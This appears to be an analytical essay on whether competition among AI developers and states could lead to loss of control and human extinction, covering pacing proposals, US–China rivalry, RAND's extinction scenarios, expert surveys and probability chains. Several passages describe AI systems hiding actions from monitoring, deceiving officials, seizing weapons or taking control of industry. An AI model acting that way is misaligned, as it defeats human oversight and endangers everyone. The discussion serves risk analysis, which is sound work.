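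Altman's promise is a small example of what Amodei calls a race to the top, in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it to avoid looking worse. Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and those companies then became much more interested in that practice. Players in Domingos and Han's experiment behaved similarly, taking fewer risks after their rival had been careful.

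In October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a trial review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but the reviewers hadn't confirmed this. Anthropic also began working with embedded evaluators. However, thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. If so, competition has limited even the outside evaluation that both companies agreed to.

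By the end of November, Amodei was asking for laws to slow the use of AI in building its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, but proposed requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic meanwhile adopted a voluntary 14-day wait as an experiment, with safety and security research exempt.

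The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is far too little. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Amodei's first essay to proposing to drive at 50 kilometres an hour instead of 90 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the new offer is closer to 85. Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a dangerous level. A 14-day wait for each would add at most 84 days. The proposed law would add 12 to 18 months, which is close to the year or two that Amodei said would help. The gap between the two delays roughly shows how much less Anthropic will do alone than it wants everyone to do together.

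In practice the delay would be shorter in both cases, since developers could keep using older models and would decide for themselves which research counted as safety work.

Critics have also questioned the motives behind these proposals. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and warnings about dangerous AI can make a product look powerful. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued that rules written for firms with large legal teams would protect the leaders from newcomers. Both suspicions are reasonable, but self-interest doesn't make a proposal wrong. A binding delay would also burden Anthropic, provided the law applied equally to all its rivals and officials enforced it.

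### Governments that want to win

American officials often describe AI as a contest the country must win. In 2024 a commission created by Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The Trump administration titled its 2025 action plan *Winning the Race*. After Amodei's September essay, Trump refused to slow down and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues note that critics of regulation, including the administration, now commonly cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

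The US government acted less consistently. It delayed some Anthropic and OpenAI releases over national security concerns, according to Prothom Alo, although Trump didn't want restrictions so strict that America would "come in second to China". Rendall and colleagues also report that mass dismissals in early 2025 removed most of the federal employees working on AI, including those working on safety. Those cuts affected recent hires across the government, so they aren't evidence that competition with China led officials to neglect AI safety.

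On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the Accord covers internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. Since it sets no limit on speed, it would reduce the risk in Gan's model only by making companies spend more on safety.

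The United States and China also took a step toward cooperation. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, Washington announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a series of talks that it calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. Amodei welcomed the hotline in the November essay, but described no further progress with China. A hotline could help prevent a crisis between states by letting one side explain quickly that an attack came from a runaway system, but it doesn't limit how fast either side develops AI.

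### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that people connected with the United States have almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote this conclusion and largely agree. They write that China doesn't obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than most officials do and benefit from policies that treat China as a rival.

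China's published aims mostly support this view. A 2017 national plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and industries use AI, not for reaching superintelligence. China clearly wants to lead in AI, but a country can want to lead in factories, robots and software sales without believing that the first superintelligence would decide everything.

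Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek says its goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the ultimate goal in September 2025. They could be racing even if their government isn't. A government would have good reason to keep a serious attempt secret, so the lack of public statements is only moderate evidence that it isn't making one. A country six to 12 months behind might prefer to follow closely and save money by copying what works.

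American chip exports are hard to reconcile with the view that Washington is in an all-out race. Advanced chips are among the most important things a rival needs, yet in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the revenue. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of export controls as a sign that the government hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing.

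American officials have defended chip exports to China as a way to keep developers there dependent on American technology. That reasoning fits an ordinary trade rivalry over market share, but it makes much less sense if the officials believe that a few months' lead could let one country dominate the world.

So Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that no race to superintelligence between the two states was fully under way, at least judging by what they have said and done in public. This weakens step 1 for states but not for companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have plenty of reason to compete even if China had no AI industry.

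A false belief that a race is under way can also start one. American officials who think China is racing may cut safety rules and speed up their own programme. If Chinese officials respond by speeding up too, the Americans will take it as proof that they were right. Rendall and colleagues worry about American talk of a race for this reason.

An earlier invented example shows how little suspicion may be needed. With a 40 percent risk of disaster when one company goes fast and a 60 percent risk when both do, being careful and going fast were both stable outcomes. Let q be the probability that the rival will go fast. A careful company can then expect

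58.8(1 − q) + 16.8q,

while a company that goes fast can expect

55.2(1 − q) + 24q.

Racing and being careful have equal expected payoffs when q, the chance that the other side will race, is one-third. If each side thinks the chance is higher than that, both will race, even though both would prefer that everyone was careful. The same would apply to two governments whose choices had these payoffs.

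Even a proposal to slow down can arouse suspicion. Amodei wants to cooperate with China but also to keep it from getting advanced chips. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. That may be propaganda, but a Chinese official could sincerely read the plan that way.

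### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Some people accept that racing is dangerous but think that losing would be worse. Aschenbrenner therefore proposes that the United States build a lead and use part of it for alignment work. The lead would also let the country oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. If a reckless rival were only days behind, the United States couldn't stop for a month without being overtaken. This is a serious argument, and it applies to companies as well as countries.

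Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reply in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the assumptions that make a race look worthwhile also make it extremely dangerous. If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, its rival would have a strong reason to sabotage the project or attack before it was finished. Whoever controlled the winning system might also dominate their own country, which would defeat the purpose of a race to protect democracy. If superintelligence wouldn't give its owner such power, coming second would be tolerable and there would be much less reason to race.

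In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who later wrote with Rendall, also doubt that the winner would completely dominate the losers. For one thing, spies might steal the leader's methods, so a lead could disappear before anyone had used it to work on safety. They prefer international cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence.

Cooperation might fail, but that supports racing only if China is certain to race, and the evidence for that is poor. If China were certain to build superintelligence as fast as it could whatever anyone else did, American restraint would mostly give it the lead. Cooperation could fail because an agreement would require each side to check the other's work, and governments may not accept that much monitoring. Even a good agreement might not last, since Rendall and colleagues expect better methods eventually to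 let people build superintelligence with ordinary hardware.

Racing also uses up the time that a lead is meant to provide. Suppose dangerous AI would arrive in eight years without a race, but a race brings it forward to four years and gives the United States a nine-month lead. Even if the United States spends the whole lead on safety, researchers get four years and nine months instead of eight years. In Aschenbrenner's favour, if Amodei is right that researchers learn most from systems already capable of misbehaving, nine months at the end could be worth more than several years at the beginning. But that is also an argument for everyone to slow down at the end, which would provide the useful months without the rush beforehand.

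The United States could lengthen its lead by slowing China down instead of speeding itself up, which is roughly Amodei's approach. Chip controls and better protection against theft would hold China back, so American developers could take more time without falling behind. But these measures might convince China that it is in a race.

Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which is still longer than their usual lead over one another. A six-week delay would use up 12 to 23 percent of that lead over China, but nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company. A company that stopped for six months to work on safety might therefore still be ahead of China, but several American rivals would have passed it.

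So far the leaders have given up small amounts of their leads. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months by holding Mythos back until June. This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's view that a leader would be willing to give up time for safety. But the United States could give up its whole lead over China only if the American companies slowed down together, and the Accord they signed in September doesn't require that.

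## Studies of whether lost control could lead to extinction

Even if the leading companies don't slow down together and people permanently lose control of AI as a result, something would still have to kill all eight billion people for humanity to go extinct. Step 4 depends on what could do that, and on whether an AI system would have any reason to do it.

### Why it is so hard to kill everyone

Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, lists three conditions a disaster would have to meet to cause extinction. It would have to kill virtually everyone, in every kind of environment where people live. Anyone left would have to be unable to stay alive or have children. And humanity would have to fail to understand the danger and respond to it in time.

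No disaster in recorded history has come close to causing human extinction. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population. The diseases that European colonists brought to the Americas killed an estimated 90 percent of the people already living there. If something killed 90 percent of people today, about 800 million would be left, roughly as many as were alive in 1750.

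In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, points out that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A disaster would have to kill 99.99995 percent of people to leave fewer than 4,000.

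These numbers make survival look a little easier than it would be. If 1 person in 10,000 survived at random, a city of a million would have 100 survivors, who would have to find one another and then find food. But survival wouldn't be random. Whole communities on islands or in remote valleys might escape together, and many already know how to live with little outside help.

Being spread out protects people much better against some disasters than others. Suppose there are 1,000 isolated, self-sufficient communities, and a disaster leaves each with only a 1 percent chance of surviving. If their chances are independent, the probability that none survives is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. But a disaster that makes the air unbreathable hits every community at once, so a thousand are no safer than one. Being spread out also gives less protection against an enemy that looks for survivors, because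 it can go back for the communities it missed.

### RAND's three scenarios

In May 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led by Vermeer of whether AI could cause human extinction. The team was a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, and they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

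The report describes three ways AI might lead to nuclear war, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government could give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI system could deceive officials with false messages or data, or it could take control of weapons without permission. The team found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's warheads, which number 12,000 or more, Vermeer writes that some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter, when smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs.

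Scientists disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites one estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, and another team's model in which far less soot reaches the upper atmosphere. Even under the first estimate, up to three billion people would survive, though they would be much less able to cope with any further disaster.

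The RAND team found extinction by disease harder to dismiss. It thought engineered pathogens could probably kill almost everyone they infected and could reach most of the world. The main obstacle to extinction is that communities would isolate themselves once they understood the threat, so an AI would have to take further action against them. By then the people who run power stations and data centres would be dead or in hiding, and the AI would probably lose its electricity. The team couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out.

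The team thinks ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move, to the poles if necessary. But factories can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world produces in a year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team calls this "a true extinction threat" that could disprove its own hypothesis, but adds that it is unclear what AI would contribute.

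Such an effort would be very hard to hide. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that somebody was releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year of a banned gas that destroys ozone, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. The RAND scenario would require releasing more than 100 times as much gas every year, even if the releases were spread over a century.

The results depend on whether each threat could reach isolated communities. Nuclear weapons destroy particular places, so they were the least likely to kill everyone. Disease spreads, but people can hide from it. Of the three, only heating the whole planet would reach everyone without anyone having to find them.

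From the three scenarios, the team worked out what an AI would need in order to kill everyone:

1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to keep running without people to maintain it;
4. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that some help it and the rest don't find out in time.

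The team concluded that an AI lacking any of these would fail to cause human extinction. But Vermeer thinks it plausible that somebody could build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposes halting AI development, because people want its benefits and the danger is so uncertain. He recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and watching for new diseases, which would also help against other causes of extinction.

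Studying each method separately probably understates the danger. The report, as quoted by The Sociable, accepts that a capable enemy might combine several methods, and that a small, weakened population could fall victim to the next natural disaster. The second danger depends heavily on how fast people recover. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long humans and their ancestors have survived, that natural hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing extinction in any year. If a collapse raised the risk to 1,000 times that limit, people would have about a 6 percent chance of dying out during a 50-year recovery and about a 44 percent chance during a 500-year one.

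### If people had already lost control

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats to humanity's survival, thinks RAND missed the main danger. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), argues that those who seize power rarely do it by killing everybody. In 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. By this reasoning, an AI would need to do only enough damage to make resistance look hopeless. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

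This objection is strong because it removes much of the difficulty RAND found. An AI in charge of the world's factories would already control physical systems, and it wouldn't need to hide anything from people who couldn't stop it. Atmospheric scientists could report a dangerous gas, but nobody could close the plant producing it. Only two of RAND's four conditions would still be in doubt: whether the AI could run without people, and whether it would aim to kill them.

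But the objection assumes that an AI beyond human control would also have something like an army. People could be unable to stop a system that copies itself across the internet and does little else. The German army could force the Netherlands to surrender because it had already invaded and could bomb other cities. An AI that people couldn't switch off would still have to acquire that kind of force, and people could cut cables, close factories and fight while it tried.

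The Observatory also complains that RAND gave no reason why a superintelligent system would limit itself to three methods that people already know about. In the discussion under the reply, one reader asked for an example of a method that RAND had overlooked. The answer was that a ruler with full control over a population can get some of its members to kill the others, as past genocides show. An AI might kill a great many people this way, but the example doesn't explain how it would kill the last of them. The perpetrators of past genocides expected to survive, and it would be harder to recruit people who knew they would be killed afterward. An AI would therefore have to deceive them to the end or use machines to kill whoever remained.

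### What would have to fail at each stage

Sienicki and Sienicki approach the question from the other side. Their October 2026 analysis doesn't start with a weapon and ask how many people it could kill. It starts with the barriers between a faulty AI system and the death of everyone, and asks how each might fail. In their main example, all of these go wrong:

- **Alignment.** The system does something its designers would have rejected.
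- **Evaluation.** Tests miss the danger, or managers ignore the results.
- **Containment.** The system has access to something important, or people act on what it tells them.
- **Governance.** Companies or regulators let it run anyway, perhaps because they expect rivals to go ahead.
- **Intervention.** Nobody with the power to stop it finds out in time.
- **Preservation and recovery.** After a worldwide catastrophe, survivors can't keep themselves alive or rebuild.

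The sequence can vary. For example, a harmful user might skip the first stage because the system would be doing what it was told. But a single barrier that works well enough can stop the whole process. In the attack on Hugging Face, the first three barriers failed and people eventually intervened.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards that look separate may depend on the same institutions, communications or information, and so may fail together. If six barriers each had a 10 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, all six would fail together one time in a million. But if there were a 1 percent chance of something that defeats all six at once, such as a system able to deceive everybody who might stop it, the risk would be at least 1 percent, or at least 10,000 times higher.

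A race could weaken several of these barriers at once by hurrying developers. It is much harder to see how it would affect the last barrier, because the ability of people on a remote island to feed themselves by fishing doesn't depend on how quickly AI companies work.

The analysis also traces how a local fault could become a worldwide catastrophe. Electricity supports communications, communications support transport, and transport brings food and medicine. If the power fails, repair crews may be unable to coordinate, which prolongs the outage. Governments may still have the engineers and equipment they need but be unable to get them to the right place. These failures could continue even if the AI system that caused the first fault had stopped running.

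A cascade like this could kill enormous numbers of people, but it spreads through the connections that modern societies depend on, so it would do the most harm in large cities and the least to people who grow their own food and have never relied on a power grid. It is therefore a much better explanation of collapse than of extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that research on cascading failures doesn't establish a route to extinction, and they give no probability for one.

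Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that catastrophic risk doesn't require hostility, whereas RAND's team found that extinction requires an actor who is trying to cause it. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Sienicki and Sienicki are also discussing collapse and permanent disempowerment, which are fairly easy to imagine happening by accident. Extinction would still require something to defeat the last barrier they describe.

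### Reasons to kill people and reasons to spare them

Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone. They argue that it could use the land, energy and materials that people take up for something else, and that its industries could make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect. It might also kill people because they could get in its way, above all by building a second superintelligence with different goals. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, likewise told AFP, in an interview carried by Prothom Alo, that a future system might attack people if it judged that they were obstructing its goals.

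The strongest reason for an AI to spare people is that it would depend on human labour until machines could run the whole economy. Richards and colleagues make this argument in their Noema essay, *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, where they also point to the many physical limits that a rogue system would have to overcome. RAND's third condition is much the same as their point about labour.

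People would pose the greatest threat to an AI early on, while they still had armies and could build rival systems, but that is also when the AI would need them most. By the time machines could run everything and the AI could safely kill everyone, people might be too weak to threaten it, so it would have less reason to attack them. It could still destroy the conditions they need to live.

Another argument is that an AI would lose very little by sparing people. The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a system that could build in space could leave the planet alone and still have almost all of that light. In a 2024 essay on LessWrong, Yudkowsky replied that being able to give something up easily isn't a reason to do so. For example, a billionaire wouldn't necessarily give $77 to a stranger who asked, even though he wouldn't miss it.

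Yudkowsky is right that an AI wouldn't have a motive to spare people just because doing so would take few resources, but a very weak motive might be enough when so little is needed. Christiano has argued on the same forum that people care slightly about what weaker creatures want, and that AI systems might come to care slightly about people. Soares replies that this kind of concern came from the particular way humans evolved, and that training an AI needn't reproduce it. Neither has much evidence. Today's models learn from a vast amount of human writing, which is full of concern for others, but nobody knows whether that concern would survive in a system that had taken over the world.

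Keeping Earth habitable would also be a bigger sacrifice at first than the comparison with the Sun suggests. A new superintelligence would have all its factories on Earth, and protecting the planet might slow them down for years. A system that cared a little about people might accept the delay. Or it might keep a few thousand people somewhere safe and use the rest of the planet, which would be appalling but wouldn't be extinction.

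### Could it happen without anyone wanting it?

RAND found that human extinction would require an actor that seeks it. That actor could be an AI that nobody meant to build, so the finding is compatible with an AI race causing extinction that no human intended. But the finding rules out the simplest scenario, in which a careless developer sets off a disaster that kills everyone without any person or machine intending it.

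*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts possible disasters by whether a state, an institution, an individual, an AI system or no one intends to kill. It counts a war as intentional if a state means to kill only its enemies and almost everyone dies as a result. Under this report's definition, that extinction would be unintended, because the state never wanted to kill its own people.

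Their story of a death that nobody intends goes roughly like this:

1. Robots become cheap and popular, and some countries give them legal rights.
2. Robots take over nearly all paid work and then much of politics, so people lose their income and their influence.
3. Machines come to do most of the buying as well as the producing, and industry increasingly serves machines.
4. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food.
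5. Most people starve within a few years, and pollution that doesn't affect machines kills others.

The earlier story of the production web, in which automated companies use up farmland, water and oxygen, ends in much the same way. Both stories describe a process that, unlike a blackout, could reach nearly everywhere. They are less convincing about why the last survivors would die. Critch and Tsimerman define their subject as the death of all or almost all humans, and their story ends with most of the remaining people dead. Solar panels would replace farms where land is flat and sunny, but it is unclear whether machines would also want every cold island and mountain valley. The story also includes some intentional killing, because robots kill some violent protesters as pests.

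Changes to the air or the temperature would be harder to escape. Human industry uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. If automated industry started at that rate, ran on nuclear power and doubled its energy use every year, its waste heat after ten years would equal about a sixth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The planet would eventually warm by more than 10°C. After another three years of growth, the eventual warming would be more than 60°C, and nobody could live on the surface. Real growth would almost certainly be much slower, but the example shows that a process could kill everyone even if nothing was searching for them.

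A system capable of running such an economy would know what it was doing to people, so their deaths wouldn't be an accident, even if they were unintended in the sense that it didn't want them. Ó hÉigeartaigh also describes an AI that changes the environment on a large scale because it is indifferent to whether people survive. Indifference could therefore replace RAND's first condition, the objective of causing extinction, but not the third, because the machines would still have to keep operating after the people who maintained them had died.

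The loss of control would also have to last, because a system that ignored human welfare for a week and then broke down wouldn't heat the oceans. *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* cites work by Cohen and colleagues (2022) on conditions in which a sufficiently competent AI that plans far ahead would make extinction likely. The paper argues that regulators could safely treat systems differently if they only imitate people. A critic in the discussion replies that no human has taken over the world because none has been able to. This is a good objection if the imitator becomes much more capable than the people it copies. In any case, developers now train their leading systems with rewards as well as examples, so the distinction offers limited reassurance.

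People could also die out by having too few children rather than by being killed, a possibility that Critch and Tsimerman mention but leave aside. If every generation were three-quarters the size of the one before, a population of eight billion would fall below 1,000 after about 55 generations, or some 1,650 years. This could happen under the mildest kind of permanent disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have few children and cannot change the conditions that discourage them from having more. The decline seems unlikely to continue to extinction, because groups that had more children would make up a growing share of the population.

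### Does the danger come from present systems?

In September 2026, *Business Today* reported that two contributors to *MIT Technology Review* disagreed about whether AI could kill everyone. One argued that, based on what AI can do now, there is no realistic way it could. The other was more cautious, because some developments that people once dismissed as speculation have become more plausible.

The first contributor is right about present systems, and RAND's conditions help to explain why. Nobody has shown that any current AI has the goal of causing human extinction or controls the machinery needed to do it, and none could run the power stations and chip factories it depends on. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that the situation was "still controllable".

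Most people who worry about extinction wouldn't disagree. Russell told AFP that the fear doesn't concern current systems, and that he thinks people misusing AI is the greater risk over the next year or two. The dispute is about future systems, and it was already going on in May 2023, when *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* challenged the signatories of the statement on extinction risk. The essay argued that if they thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. If they meant systems that needed a major scientific advance nobody could foresee, it argued, more urgent harms deserved more attention.

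The second half of that argument is weaker than the first. A danger that is years away can still need attention now if preparing for it takes years. But the essay is right that people should say which systems they mean. They shouldn't use an incident involving a badly contained coding agent to make a warning about a superintelligence that controls the world's industry seem more urgent.

Russell argues that we shouldn't be reassured when nobody can describe how a superintelligence would kill us, because chimpanzees probably couldn't give all the right answers if asked how humans might wipe them out. This is a good argument against anyone who claims to have proved extinction impossible. But it isn't evidence that an unknown method exists, and it would apply equally well to any imagined danger from a more intelligent being. Even a superintelligence would have to obey the laws of physics and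 would need a source of energy.

The most useful warning sign may therefore be progress in robotics rather than advances in AI software. If robots could mine metals, repair power lines and make chips without human help, one of the best reasons to expect people to survive would be gone. Competition between companies could speed this up, as could rivalry between states that want their industries and armies to keep working without foreign suppliers or human soldiers.

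## Expert estimates and the dispute over their worth

No experiment, incident or scenario study can give the probability that an AI race will end in human extinction, so researchers have asked AI specialists and experienced forecasters how likely they think extinction is. Almost all of these surveys ask about extinction from AI in general. An estimate of 5 percent might include extinction caused by a system that a single, unhurried developer built, or by a disease that terrorists designed with AI's help, so it doesn't show how much of the danger comes from racing.

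### The main surveys

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues to take a survey, and about 15 percent did. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the answers of 2,778 researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked 1,321 of the researchers how likely it was that future progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high numbers.

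Other respondents, chosen at random, got slightly different questions. One version covered only the next 100 years, and its median answer was also 5 percent. Another asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI, and its median was 10 percent. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them together, yet its median was higher. Each person saw only one version, so no individual was inconsistent, but the wording affected the answers.

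AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, 10 percent of recipients replied, and it analyzed 1,580 responses. The median answer to the general question had doubled to 10 percent, but the mean had risen only to 18.3 percent. People like round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 when only a few respondents change their answers. Across all three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents answered at least 10 percent, so a small shift the other way would have lowered the median.

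When asked what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent of the respondents chose a faster pace, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one.

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts, including AI specialists, and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. They made forecasts, argued about them in teams and could then revise them. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Months of argument did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

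| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, at any time | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 10% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

The lower half of the table covers only extinction, which may explain some of the difference. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* on the survey that it can't tell how much of its respondents' probability was for literal extinction, but that some evidence suggests the share was low.

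The Institute now runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In a newer round, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population. Such a catastrophe could leave seven billion people alive, so even a high estimate would not mean that extinction is likely.

Only *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed experts directly about racing. It reports a Delphi study of 272 specialists, a method in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. They rated the severity of 24 risks on a scale of 1 to 5. "Competitive dynamics", meaning a race that makes developers or states more likely to release unsafe systems, scored 3.49, tied with two others for the highest score. On average, the experts who rated it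 gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before, and a 7 percent chance if they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

But "catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina did that much financial damage in 2005. According to the study, forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. The experts think racing is dangerous, but their 16.6 percent is not an estimate of the chance that it kills everyone.

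### Public statements and personal estimates

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety organised a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". The statement didn't mention competition, and because it gave no probability, someone who put the risk at 1 percent could sign it alongside someone who put it at 50 percent.

Some researchers have since estimated the probability. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his former colleague Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values, wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance of extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The newspaper's summary changed the period to "this decade", which would end about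 six years earlier.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also says at least 10 percent, which he calls "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50 percent. Paul Christiano's warning concerns loss of control, which is step 3, not step 4. He sees a "meaningful risk" that it will be catastrophic and irreversible "in the very near term", as quoted by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

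The personal estimate closest to the claim about a race comes from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. According to a press report cited in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he estimated a 70 percent risk of extinction within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. This doesn't show how much racing adds to the risk, because the figure doesn't include the risk with those measures. If that risk were 60 percent, for example, racing would add 10 percentage points.

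### Multiplying through the steps

Another way to reach an estimate is to break the argument into steps and put a probability on each. Carlsmith did this in the 2021 report on power-seeking AI. Each probability after the first is conditional, meaning that it assumes all the earlier steps have happened. Slightly simplified, the steps and Carlsmith's figures were:

1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand power and beat people at the tasks that confer it: 65 percent.
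2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80 percent.
3. Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look ready to deploy: 40 percent.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65 percent.
5. This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently disempowered: 40 percent.
6. The disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe: 95 percent.

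Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 5 percent.

Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent in 2022. The estimate covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and none of its steps covers competition separately.

The method makes disagreements easier to see without resolving them. Reviewers of the report gave their own probabilities, which ranged from 0.00002 percent (David Thorstad) to more than 77 percent (Nate Soares).

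Much smaller disagreements also add up. Here are two invented sets of probabilities for the four steps of the race argument:

| Step | Less worried | More worried |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rivals race | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2. Racing makes them accept more risk or delegate more to AI | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 3. Humans lose control | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4. Extinction follows | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **All four** | **2.4%** | **18.9%** |

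The two people differ by at most 0.3 on any step, but one person's estimate of the total risk is nearly eight times the other's. Most of the gap comes from steps 3 and 4. If the more worried person accepted the other's figure for step 4 and changed nothing else, their total would fall from 18.9 to 7.6 percent.

Both totals include some risk that would exist without a race, because people might lose control anyway. Suppose the less worried person thinks the chance of losing control would be 0.2 if everyone slowed down, instead of 0.3. Racing then adds 0.1 at step 3, which raises the risk of extinction by 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, a third of the original figure. However, the chain leaves out a path that skips step 3, in which leaders start a war because they fear a rival's AI.

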